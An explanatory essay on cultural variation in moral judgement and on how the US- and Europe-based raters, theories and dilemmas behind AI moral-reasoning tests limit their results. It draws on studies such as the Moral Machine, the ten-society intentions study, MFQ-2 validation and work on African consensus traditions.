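# Cultural variation in ethics and the Western framing of tests of AI moral reasoning

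## What it means to test a machine's moral reasoning across cultures

A large language model ("model" for short), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in answer to a prompt. People in many countries ask these models moral questions, such as whether to report a relative to the police, how to divide an inheritance, or what a grown child owes a parent. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have built tests of how good the answers are. Most of these tests rely on dilemmas, ethical theories and human judges from North America and Europe. It is unclear how far the results hold in societies where people weigh moral considerations differently or leave such decisions to different people.

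In a 2024 study, for example, Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and three colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the New York Times column in which he answers readers' letters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants, all in the US, rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. They saw no significant difference in nuance. They did not know that a machine had written some of the advice. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the team's conclusion that such models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

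That conclusion goes well beyond the ratings. They show that American adults liked the advice, which helps predict whether Americans will take it, but they don't show that the advice was expert. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that it was "wrongheaded" to trust the average of casual raters over a judgement to which Appiah had given long thought. The raters were also all American, a limit that Dillion's team acknowledged and that related studies partly share. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) had 299 US adults rate GPT-4. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) added clergy and academics to its panel for the same model, but the academics all came from universities in the US and Europe.

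### How a society's norms get into a model

A model first learns to predict text. Developers gather an enormous corpus, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model estimates which token comes next, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token a little more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the goal as maximising Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is a token, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ stands for the parameters.

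The formula contains nothing about morality, so moral content first comes from the corpus. This is the earlier of two points at which one culture's norms can enter. If the corpus holds thousands of English discussions about moving one's mother into a care home and a few dozen in Yoruba, the model has far more chance to learn the English pattern of argument. Cleaning the corpus can narrow it further. One widely used collection keeps only English web pages, and van Duijn and colleagues note that automated filters can wrongly discard writing even in American dialects such as African American English.

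To turn a text predictor into an adviser, developers train it on examples of instructions and good answers, and then on people's preferences. The preference stage is the other point at which cultural values can enter the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) describes this stage in three steps. People rate or rank the model's answers. A separate "reward model" learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters think that good moral advice tells people to follow their own wishes, the model will learn to give that advice.

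*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on an early model called InstructGPT, openly describes its raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The researchers also wrote the contractors' instructions. Most comparisons had only one rater, and when several contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. The raters for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American.

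These records are old, and developers now use a stronger model to supply many of the ratings, or train against a written set of principles, which somebody still has to choose. *Governing AI through character*, an analysis of the public documents of the AI company Anthropic, calls this step "moral compression", in which a company turns many moral languages and unsettled disagreements into a short principle, a label or a score that a training process can use. The company's own judgement goes into that choice before any user has asked a question.

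### Acceptable answers and good reasons

Researchers usually test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, so that they can compare one model with another. A simple moral benchmark might hold a thousand short stories, each labelled "acceptable" or "wrong", and count how often a model's verdict matches the label. The items can later be used for training too, in which case the model learns the benchmark's outlook. The developers of Delphi, an early moral-judgement model, fine-tuned it on five moral benchmarks. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites an analysis suggesting that Delphi's principles leaned towards liberal Western views, placing personal autonomy ahead of community and divinity.

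A model whose verdicts match people's shows moral performance, meaning it produces answers that people judge morally acceptable. Moral competence also requires that it produce those answers because it has recognised and weighed the morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, drew this distinction in *Nature* in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the team started from the linguist Noam Chomsky's contrast between a speaker's knowledge of a language and the use of that knowledge on a given occasion.

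When a person gives sensible advice on many unfamiliar cases, that is decent evidence of moral competence. The same advice is weaker evidence when it comes from a model that may have read the cases, the standard answers and the commentary on them during training. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem: a model can imitate moral reasoning without having any stable moral commitments.

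One remedy is to change the details of a case and check whether the answer changes when it should. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the Nature paper, teaches, gives an example. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent adviser's answer would take account of the party but not the weekday. People from different cultures, though, disagree about which details are relevant. The weekday does not excuse a lie anywhere, but for an observant Jew it matters a great deal whether a friend's request for a lift to the airport comes on a Saturday. In some families it matters which of two quarrelling brothers is the elder. A test designer who treats such details as irrelevant will mark down a model for taking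 them into account.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent claims of poor moral reasoning in models are overstated. In the study, leading models wrote rubrics (lists of the points that a good analysis of a case should cover), and these captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in rubrics that people had written. This is evidence that models can find morally relevant considerations. But the figure measures agreement with particular rubric-writers, so what it means for a user in another society depends on what those writers thought worth listing.

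### Four ways to answer a letter

Ethical theories differ over what makes an act right. Suppose a man discovers that his elder brother has been paying his own rent with their widowed mother's savings, and asks whether to tell her.

A utilitarian adviser recommends the act with the best overall consequences, even if it harms someone. If the brother can repay the money within months and the news would wreck the mother's health, the adviser may tell the man to keep quiet and make sure the money is repaid. A deontological adviser keeps to duties and prohibitions even when breaking them would bring better results. The savings are the mother's and hiding the theft wrongs her, so the man should tell her. A virtue ethicist puts character first, considering what an honest and kind person would do in his place, and treats silence out of cowardice as a fault even if all ends well. In role ethics, a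 person's duties depend chiefly on relationships and positions such as child, elder or ruler. Some philosophers read Confucian ethics this way. The man is a son and also a younger brother, so perhaps he owes the elder a chance to confess first, or should take the matter to an uncle. A neighbour who found the same bank statement would have different duties.

None of the theories fixes an answer by itself, since two utilitarians can disagree about the mother's health. But each directs attention to certain facts, so the choice of theory matters for a test. A utilitarian asks how much money is gone, and a role ethicist asks who is older. *AMULED* notes that early work on ethical machines usually built in a single theory, such as deontology or utilitarianism. Newer tests cover more theories. For *MoReBench*, Chiu et al. (2026) wrote 150 items to test whether models can reason within five major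 frameworks. The models favored some of them, including Kant's deontology and Bentham's act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure and pain it produces. Both come from eighteenth-century Europe. Chiu et al. suggest that the preference may be a side effect of common training methods.

### What people believe, what is right, and what a model should say

Suppose a woman asks a model whether she may take a job in another city against her father's wishes, and most people in her country would say no. What most people there believe is a descriptive question, which a good survey can answer. Whether she would do wrong by going is a normative question, which a survey cannot settle because the majority can be mistaken. What the model should tell her is a practical question. The answer depends partly on the other two questions and partly on factors such as her safety, the law, how much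 information the model has about her family, and whether a foreign company should take sides at all.

Tests of AI often measure one thing and are reported as measuring another. For example, a benchmark that scores a model by its agreement with survey answers measures how accurately the model describes people's moral views, but its users may report the score as moral quality. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace a related imbalance to the psychology the tests draw on. Researchers have relied on descriptive frameworks such as Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts the kinds of moral concern people have, and Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. As a result, they mostly check whether a model's output fits human values, and seldom whether the model can identify the norm that governs a situation and apply it correctly.

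MedEthEx, an older program for medical ethics, learned from a trainer who weighed four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) in each case and then named the right response. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. It predicted what one particular ethicist would advise, but its users wanted to know what they should do for a patient. The article also argues that any such system needs good grounds for its moral guidance and legitimate authority over people who disagree. Better prediction does not provide either of these. OpenAI's researchers conceded something similar about InstructGPT when they wrote that nobody can train a system to fit everyone's preferences at once.

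Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a culture or standpoint. In its cultural form, the right act for a community is whatever its norms require, so an accurate description of those norms largely answers the normative question too. Philosophers disagree about whether differences between societies give this view any support. Moral pluralism, a different position, holds that several moral values or outlooks can be reasonable and cannot all be reduced to one. A pluralist can therefore accept that loyalty to a father and a daughter's independence both count, and still condemn forced marriage everywhere.

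A person can call for more varied tests or raters without being a relativist. González Barman and colleagues want a wider range of people to rate models because contrasting viewpoints expose one another's blind spots, which makes sense only if there are mistakes to expose. The Nature paper by Haas and colleagues suggests a worldwide effort to develop "culturally specific evaluations of moral competence", according to UAB Reporter. It is harder to say which answers such an evaluation should count as correct, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* asks what the ground truth could be, given moral pluralism.

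### WEIRD samples and the word "Western"

Moral tests for AI take many of their materials from psychology, which has drawn most of its evidence from a small part of humanity. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called this group WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cited a count of the leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of the people studied came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which held 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted only of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

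A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere respond alike, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies of perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and other subjects and found substantial variation, with WEIRD people often at the extremes. They still expected human minds to share many features, but argued that researchers cannot tell which ones are shared while they study mainly one kind of society.

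A difference in results can also mislead. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The Lamalera of Indonesia make very generous offers, and the Tsimane and Machiguenga of South America make very low ones. *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments* (Baumard and Sperber, 2010) suggests that the players may share a sense of fairness but understand the game differently. The Lamalera hunt together and may see the money as joint property, while the Tsimane and Machiguenga grow food on their own and may see it as theirs to keep. The same can happen with a moral dilemma translated word for word. If readers in two countries make different assumptions about who owns a house or supports a grandmother in the story, they are judging two different cases.

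Researchers often use a few broad dimensions, best known from the work of Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, to describe how societies differ. Individualism is the tendency to see people as separate agents who look after themselves and their closest family, while collectivism is the tendency to see them as members of lasting groups that protect them and expect loyalty in return. Power distance is the degree to which people with less power accept and expect that others have more. In a society with high power distance, the younger brother in the example may find it improper to confront the elder at all. Scores on these dimensions are averages for whole countries, and they are poor predictors of what any one person will think.

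"Western" is an even cruder label. In the journal count it covered North America, Europe, Australia and Israel. Henrich and colleagues also expected differences between Americans and other Westerners, and between university-educated Americans and the rest, so they compared these groups too, and they warned against placing all these contrasts on a single scale. "Non-Western" is less informative still, since it covers the Lamalera and the Machiguenga, whose results in the ultimatum game were at opposite extremes, as well as Japan, which is educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Even the New York column is hard to call "Western", since Appiah grew up in Ghana. The terms remain useful shorthand for where most tests come from, but a finding about raters is clearer when their country and group are stated. In Dillion's study, the raters were US adults recruited online.

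## How moral judgements differ between societies and what they share

Researchers who want to compare moral judgements across societies first have to decide which judgements are moral. From the 1970s, the American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators told young children about a child who hits another and a child who wears pyjamas to school, and the children reacted very differently to the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel later defined moral wrongs as those involving harm, injustice or the violation of rights. A rule against wearing pyjamas is a convention because the school could drop it and another school may never have had it, but hitting would still be wrong if a teacher permitted it.

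The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this definition too narrow for much of the world. In the 1980s, he, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed Hindus in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar and Americans in Chicago. In one of their cases, an eldest son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. Brahmans in Bhubaneswar ranked this among the most serious wrongs of all the cases, while the Americans saw little to object to.

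Shweder later sorted moral concerns into three ethics. The ethic of autonomy covers harm, rights and fairness between individuals. The ethic of community covers the duties of a person's role, respect for rank and the interests of the group. The ethic of divinity covers purity and the sacred order. The son has done nothing wrong under the ethic of autonomy, since he has hurt nobody and broken no agreement. Under the ethic of community he has failed as an eldest son, and under the ethic of divinity he has polluted himself during mourning.

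People within the same country can rely on different ethics. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) asked children and adults in Brazil and the United States about acts that are offensive but hurt no one, such as eating the family dog after a car has killed it. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development*, Americans answered more in terms of autonomy than of community or divinity, but so did people of high social status, and the Brazilian participants had a broader idea of what morality covers.

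Turiel and his colleagues replied to Shweder that the Brahmans and the Americans may share a principle and disagree about the facts. A Brahman who believes that the son's meal endangers his father's soul condemns the son for doing harm, and an American who believed the same might agree. They argued that other apparent moral differences are differences of convention that people take seriously. *Moral Development in Culture*, a chapter by the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb written from Turiel's side of the debate, cites a series of experiments in which children and adults changed their moral judgements when their understanding of the relevant facts changed.

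The point about facts is a good one, and it also applies to many quarrels within a single country, but it can be stretched too far. If harm includes harm to souls, ancestors and next year's crops, it is hard to think of a rule that Turiel's definition would leave out. There is also evidence against the point about convention. If moral wrongs do not depend on permission, people should condemn them equally wherever they happen and whatever the local leaders think. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it.

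### A friend's wedding and a stranger's ticket

People can also agree on the moral considerations but rank them differently. Joan Miller and David Bersoff (1992) gave people in India and the United States dilemmas in which a duty to another person conflicts with justice. *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* recounts the best-known dilemma. A man is carrying the ring to his friend's wedding when he loses his train ticket. After trying everything else he can think of, he must either steal a ticket from a rich man or miss the train. Across all the dilemmas, most Indians put the duty to the other person first, while most Americans put justice first.

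People who choose one answer may still care about the other consideration. An American who decides against taking the ticket may feel terrible about the wedding. Because the method forces a choice, it shows which obligation people put first but not how close the decision was. It would also be a mistake to treat one answer as more advanced. Kohlberg's stages of moral development put reasoning from abstract principles at the top, and *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* sets out the objection that this ranking treats a Western habit as a universal standard.

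One explanation for such differences is relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can leave old relationships and form new ones. It is high in the United States and low in Japan. Where it is low, someone who lets down a friend may have trouble finding another, and so has a practical reason, largely independent of values, to put the friend first.

### Accidents, intentions and excuses

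Most legal systems treat an accidental killing as less serious than a murder, and psychologists had long assumed that people everywhere judge by intentions in much the same way. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Himba cattle herders in Namibia, and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The two Western ones were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

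Each participant heard four short stories in which someone struck another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose and in others by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for his own. Other versions did not state the intention but gave the person a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what others would think of the person.

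Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher were about five times as high when there was an intention or a motive. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect overall on Yasawa or among the Himba. In the part of the Pacific that includes Yasawa, anthropologists have described a norm against guessing at the reasons for other people's behaviour.

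A second set of stories concerned excuses for hitting someone. Every society accepted self-defence and necessity, which in this story meant hitting a man to get at a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes did a great deal to excuse the attacker in Los Angeles but nothing on Yasawa. No society judged the attacker less harshly for sincerely believing that it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up. Barrett and colleagues concluded that reasons for acting affect moral judgement everywhere, but to widely varying degrees.

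The results for single societies need cautious interpretation because the samples were small. About 32 people took part in each society, and roughly eight of them heard any one of the sixteen versions of the first set of stories. An effect could exist on Yasawa even if it was not statistically significant there.

Barrett himself later argued against ranking whole societies by how much they care about intentions. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) point out that the same people consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. In many regions of Madagascar, people believe that incest causes failed crops and dead children even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket, the same villagers expect an apology and a replacement if it was an accident, and a village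 assembly and punitive damages if it was deliberate. Astuti and Bloch (2015), who studied these beliefs, think in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people faced with incest consider blame but are more troubled by the question of what society would become.

Something similar may explain why, in many societies, a killer's family owes the same compensation for an accident as for a murder. Barrett and Saxe cite a search of an archive of ethnographies in which 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule of this kind, usually for homicide. They read most of these rules as ways to compensate the victim's family for its loss rather than to judge how wicked the killer was. American drivers likewise owe a speeding fine whether or not they noticed the limit.

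Barrett and Saxe also make a weaker argument from the statistics of the ten-society study. They note that the societies differed more in how harshly they judged each kind of wrong (a variance of 0.64) than in the general weight they gave to intent (0.26). But the first figure does not measure the role of intent. The relevant figure is the variation between societies in how the weight of intent changed from one story to the next, estimated at 0.23 in a separate model. This is about as large as the variation in the general weight given to intent, so the data support both a difference between societies and a difference between situations.

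### Whom to save

The largest body of cross-cultural moral data comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and clicked on the outcome they preferred. Usually they were choosing which of two groups of characters would die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Researchers have since given the same dilemmas to language models.

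The program varied nine attributes, including the characters' age, sex, number, fitness and social status and whether they were crossing legally. For each attribute the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival. For age this is

Δ = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old),

averaged over all the other attributes. A Δ of 0 would mean that age made no difference. The worldwide figure was 0.49, which means that when young and old faced each other, visitors saved the young about three times in four. The other strong preferences were for saving humans over pets and for saving more lives.

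Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster held North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and people there had a much weaker preference for the young. The "Southern" cluster was made up of Latin America, France and places with French influence. People there favoured women and the fit more strongly, and favoured humans over pets less strongly. The labels are loose, since Kenya and South Africa fell into the Western cluster, as Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* notes.

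People in more individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with more unequal incomes distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

The clusters show how countries differ but not what they have in common. Before grouping the countries, the researchers standardised the scores, so that each one recorded how far a country stood from the average relative to the usual spread. This is a sensible way to find groups, but a country in the Eastern cluster may well prefer to save the young, only less strongly than others do. The samples were also self-selected and ranged from 101 people in one country to 448,125 in another. Awad and colleagues describe the respondents as close to the connected, tech-savvy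 public that might buy a driverless car early, and warn policymakers against treating the data as definitive.

Visitors could not decline to answer. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed a ban on distinguishing between potential victims by age or other personal features. A visitor who agreed with the commission still had to choose between a child and a pensioner. The closest they could come to abstaining was to follow a rule that ignored the characters, such as always letting the car drive straight on.

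The same website offered three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar from five people to a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the boxcar hits the one person and stops. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the boxcar's path to stop it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology*, another team's study of how physical contact affects such judgements in 45 countries, reports that people in every country were more willing to accept the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge.

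The order suggests that people everywhere are sensitive to some of the same features, such as the use of physical force and the use of a person as a means. The share of people who accept the sacrifice, however, varied a good deal. Earlier reports of a gap between East and West came mostly from comparing the United States with China or Japan. In the larger dataset, acceptance in the United States was among the highest in the West, and acceptance in China and Japan was among the lowest in Asia, so those comparisons probably exaggerated the gap.

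Relational mobility predicted the differences between countries fairly well, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because a reputation for coldness does more harm where friends are hard to replace, and other experiments have found that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person to save five. Those experiments were done in Western countries, though, and the correlations depend largely on a handful of Asian countries.

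These samples were also skewed. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave details about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Evidence from villages is thin and mixed. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in the remote Yalimo valley of Papua, Indonesia, had a weaker preference for the utilitarian choice than Canadians did, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of that choice among small farmers in Nicaragua.

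### Asking people about their moral concerns

Researchers can ask people about their moral concerns directly instead of inferring them from dilemmas. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, builds on Shweder's work. Its supporters think that people are born with several moral intuitions in rough form and that each culture revises them. The theory's current questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has six statements for each of six foundations: care for those who suffer, equality of treatment and outcome, proportionality (rewards that match contributions), loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity of body and spirit. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each of the 36 statements describes them. Researchers often combine care and equality into an "individualizing" score and the other four into a "binding" score.

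An earlier version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire had serious faults, including low values of a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement on a scale also agree with the rest, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, cite values as low as 0.24 for the old version. The new version, which its developers tested in 19 populations, does better. For *The immorality of too much money*, Trager and Atari (2025) gave it to 4,351 people in 20 countries and found average alphas from 0.72 for purity to 0.86 for care.

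Even a reliable scale may not allow comparisons between countries. For that it also needs measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Suppose that a questionnaire on respect for authority contains the statement "Pupils should stand when a teacher enters the room". A simple model of the answers is

answer = τ + λ × respect + error,

where λ is how strongly the answer depends on respect for authority, and τ is how readily people agree for other reasons. Imagine two countries with the same average respect, 3, and the same λ, 1. In the first, schools have always required pupils to stand, and people agree out of habit, so τ is 1 and the average answer is 4. In the second there is no such custom, τ is 0 and the average answer is 3. A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that people in the first country respect authority more,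 when all that differs is a school rule.

Statisticians check for this in four steps. They test whether the same statements belong together in both groups, then whether each λ is the same in both, then each τ, and finally the size of the errors. Many hold that researchers should compare averages only if the first three checks pass. Others find this too strict and worry that it throws away real findings.

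Scales can fail even within Europe. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a short Dutch form of the old questionnaire to 1,496 students at one university in Ghent, Belgium. They could not get the five-foundation model to work at all, so they used a three-foundation model. That model failed the second step of testing whether it measured the same things in women and men.

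*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) tested the new version in Ghana by re-analysing the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at one university, who had filled in the questionnaire in English. About half were Akan, the country's largest ethnic group. The model with six foundations fitted well, but alpha was only 0.58 for purity and 0.40 for the combined individualizing score, which means that answers to the statements within each score were not very consistent with one another.

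The bigger problem was the division into individualizing and binding concerns. Once Wild and colleagues allowed for measurement error, the two correlated at 0.97, making them practically the same. Trainees who scored high on care also tended to score high on loyalty and authority, while equality stood apart from the rest. Calling Ghanaians more "binding" than Americans would therefore rely on a distinction that hardly exists in the Ghanaian answers.

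One possible explanation for this is that Akan ethics treats care and loyalty as parts of one communal duty, as Wild and colleagues point out, quoting the proverb "A person is a person through other persons". If so, the questionnaire separates values that these trainees do not. Another possibility is that some people agree strongly with any statement that sounds virtuous. The averages for care, loyalty and authority were all above 4 out of 5, which left little room for differences to appear. The scale passed all four steps of a test for measurement invariance between women and men. However, the team studied only one country, so the results cannot show whether a 4.3 for authority in Ghana means the same as a 4.3 in Japan.

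### Rules that recur across societies

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues start from the purpose of moral rules. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim already thought that social rules serve to hold a society together. Curry's more specific theory, morality as cooperation, is based on several recurring problems of living together that people can solve to mutual benefit and that game theory describes. Relatives gain by helping one another because they share genes. Members of a group gain by coordinating. Two people who trade favours both gain, provided neither cheats. Rivals for the same thing can avoid a costly fight if one shows strength and the other gives way, if they divide it, or if they let whoever had it first keep it.

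Curry uses these problems to predict that people will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral judgements of these behaviours in ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies from around the world. They found 962 passages recording a judgement of one of the seven, and the judgement was favourable in 961. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer recorded admiration for stealing openly as a display of dominance.

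This is strong evidence that people approve of the same broad kinds of conduct nearly everywhere. However, the researchers did not find all seven in the records of every society, and the records contain only what visiting ethnographers thought worth writing down. The theory also has no obvious place for purity, though Trager and Atari mention that it might fit because people who restrain their appetites may seem more reliable partners.

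A shared list of rules also does not settle what to do when two of them conflict. The man with the wedding ring has to choose between loyalty to a friend and respect for property. Both are on Curry's list, and presumably most people in India and the United States accept both.

### Disagreement inside a society

All these comparisons assign one score or one verdict to a whole country or people. Wainryb objects that this treats the view of whoever has the most say as everyone's. Her evidence comes partly from the Druze of northern Israel, a religious community organised around the authority of fathers and husbands. She and Turiel asked Druze men, women and girls about quarrels within a family. Participants of both sexes said that a wife should give way if her husband objected to her plans, but should not interfere with his, because he was free to decide for himself.

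Most of the women and girls advised giving way to the husband's or father's demands, but also said that these demands were unfair and violated the rights of wives and daughters. They advised giving way because a woman who refused might face divorce, violence or being thrown out of the house. If researchers had asked only what a wife should do, they would have found agreement and missed the complaint. Wainryb also cites interviews in which Indian adults described personal ambitions that conflicted with their families' wishes. Most said they had put these ambitions off until later in life, when nobody could disinherit them.

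Shweder's answer draws on a study he and Usha Menon did of Hindu women in Bhubaneswar who complained loudly about their lives at home and were slow to do their chores. They concluded that these women were annoyed with their families but still believed in the moral order behind the domestic arrangement, with its ideals of duty, self-discipline and service. Wainryb replies that Menon and Shweder never say what real opposition would look like, so any protest could count as grumbling. Each interpretation could be right about some women, and the only way to tell which applies is to ask the women directly whether the arrangement is fair, as the Druze study did.

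In the ten-society study of intentions, the overall harshness of moral judgements varied about as much between individuals within a society (0.81) as between societies (1.05). Wainryb cites a review of research since 1980 which found that differences between individualist and collectivist societies were neither large nor systematic. Trager and Atari asked people in 20 countries whether it is morally wrong to have too much money. People in richer and more equal countries, such as Belgium and Switzerland, were more likely to say yes, but opinions varied widely within every country.

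The Moral Machine results seem to point the other way. Nearly half a million visitors gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these shifted any preference by as much as 0.1 or reversed its direction. But the visitors were alike in other ways, since all had chosen to spend time on a website about driverless cars, which was first in English and later translated. The characters they judged were also strangers, none presented as the visitor's husband or father, so the experiment could not detect the kind of disagreement Wainryb found among the Druze.

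## Community-based and hierarchical ways of deciding what is right

The Druze women who called a husband's demands unfair, yet advised giving way to them, judged what was right and also recognised who gets to decide. Societies differ on both. A decision tradition is a community's established way of settling what should be done. It governs who may raise a question, whom they must consult, who makes the final decision and what makes it binding. Two families with the same values can reach different decisions because different people took part. This also matters for AI advice, since usually only one of the people involved describes the situation to the model.

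Suppose a seventy-year-old widow has incurable stomach cancer. Her doctors have told her elder son, who asks them to tell her she has an ulcer. Her brother agrees with him, but her daughter thinks she should know. The widow does not know there is a decision to make, so she cannot raise the question, and nobody can ask whether she wants to know without revealing that there is bad news.

Philosophers, jurists and anthropologists have written at length about four traditions that would handle this case differently: African consensus and ubuntu, Confucian role ethics, Islamic consultation and legal opinion, and South Asian councils. Each tradition has critics among its own people, and none describes how everyone in its region behaves.

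### Consensus and ubuntu in African philosophy

In *Democracy by Consensus*, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu (2001) proposed that African states replace party competition with decision by consensus, which he believed his own people, the Ashanti, had practised before colonial rule. He distinguished agreement about what is true or right from agreement about what to do. People who still disagree after a full discussion can stay deadlocked, do what a minority or the majority wants, or compromise. In a compromise, they trim each proposal until everyone can accept the result as what they will do, even if nobody thinks it is what ought to be done.

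Wiredu insists that nobody should change a moral belief merely out of goodwill. Members of the group instead set aside their disagreement so that they can act together, and the decision binds them because they all took part in making it.

The son and daughter could agree on a compromise of this kind, in which the doctor volunteers nothing but truthfully answers whatever their mother asks. However, she has taken no part in this agreement, and Wiredu starts from the principle that people normally have a moral right not to have their interests affected by actions they have not consented to. By that standard, a family council that leaves her out has not reached a consensus. He also accepts that some disagreements allow no compromise, such as one between a slave and a slave master about human freedom.

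The historical part of Wiredu's argument is weak. He relied on a book by Kofi Busia, who described how each Ashanti lineage elected a head to sit on the town council. Each town council sent a representative to a regional council, and each regional council sent one to the king's council. Ani (2021), in *The Challenge of Working with Believable Instead of Historically Verifiable Claims*, points out that Busia never uses the word "consensus". Wiredu says both that the Ashanti had no old word for voting and that they deliberately rejected majority rule, but Ani replies that they must have known what majority rule was to reject it.

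Scholars also disagree about how such councils came to agree. According to *Rationality and Consensus in Kwasi Wiredu's Traditional African Polities*, Wiredu thought that rational persuasion produced agreement, while the Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Eze thought that non-rational factors were crucial. *Critical Reflections On Wiredu's Consensual Democracy* also faults Wiredu for neglecting oaths, covenants and belief in the supernatural. If these criticisms are right, a junior member's agreement may sometimes have reflected awe or fear, which a modern family could reproduce by copying the procedure.

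Ubuntu, a word for humanness in several southern African languages, also refers to an ethic based on relationships. In a chapter of *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (Ukpokolo, 2017), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz explains that for many African thinkers, the basic moral aim is to become a real person through communion with others. He divides communion into identity, which is thinking of oneself and others as a "we" and sharing projects, and solidarity, which is caring about others' good and helping them for their own sake.

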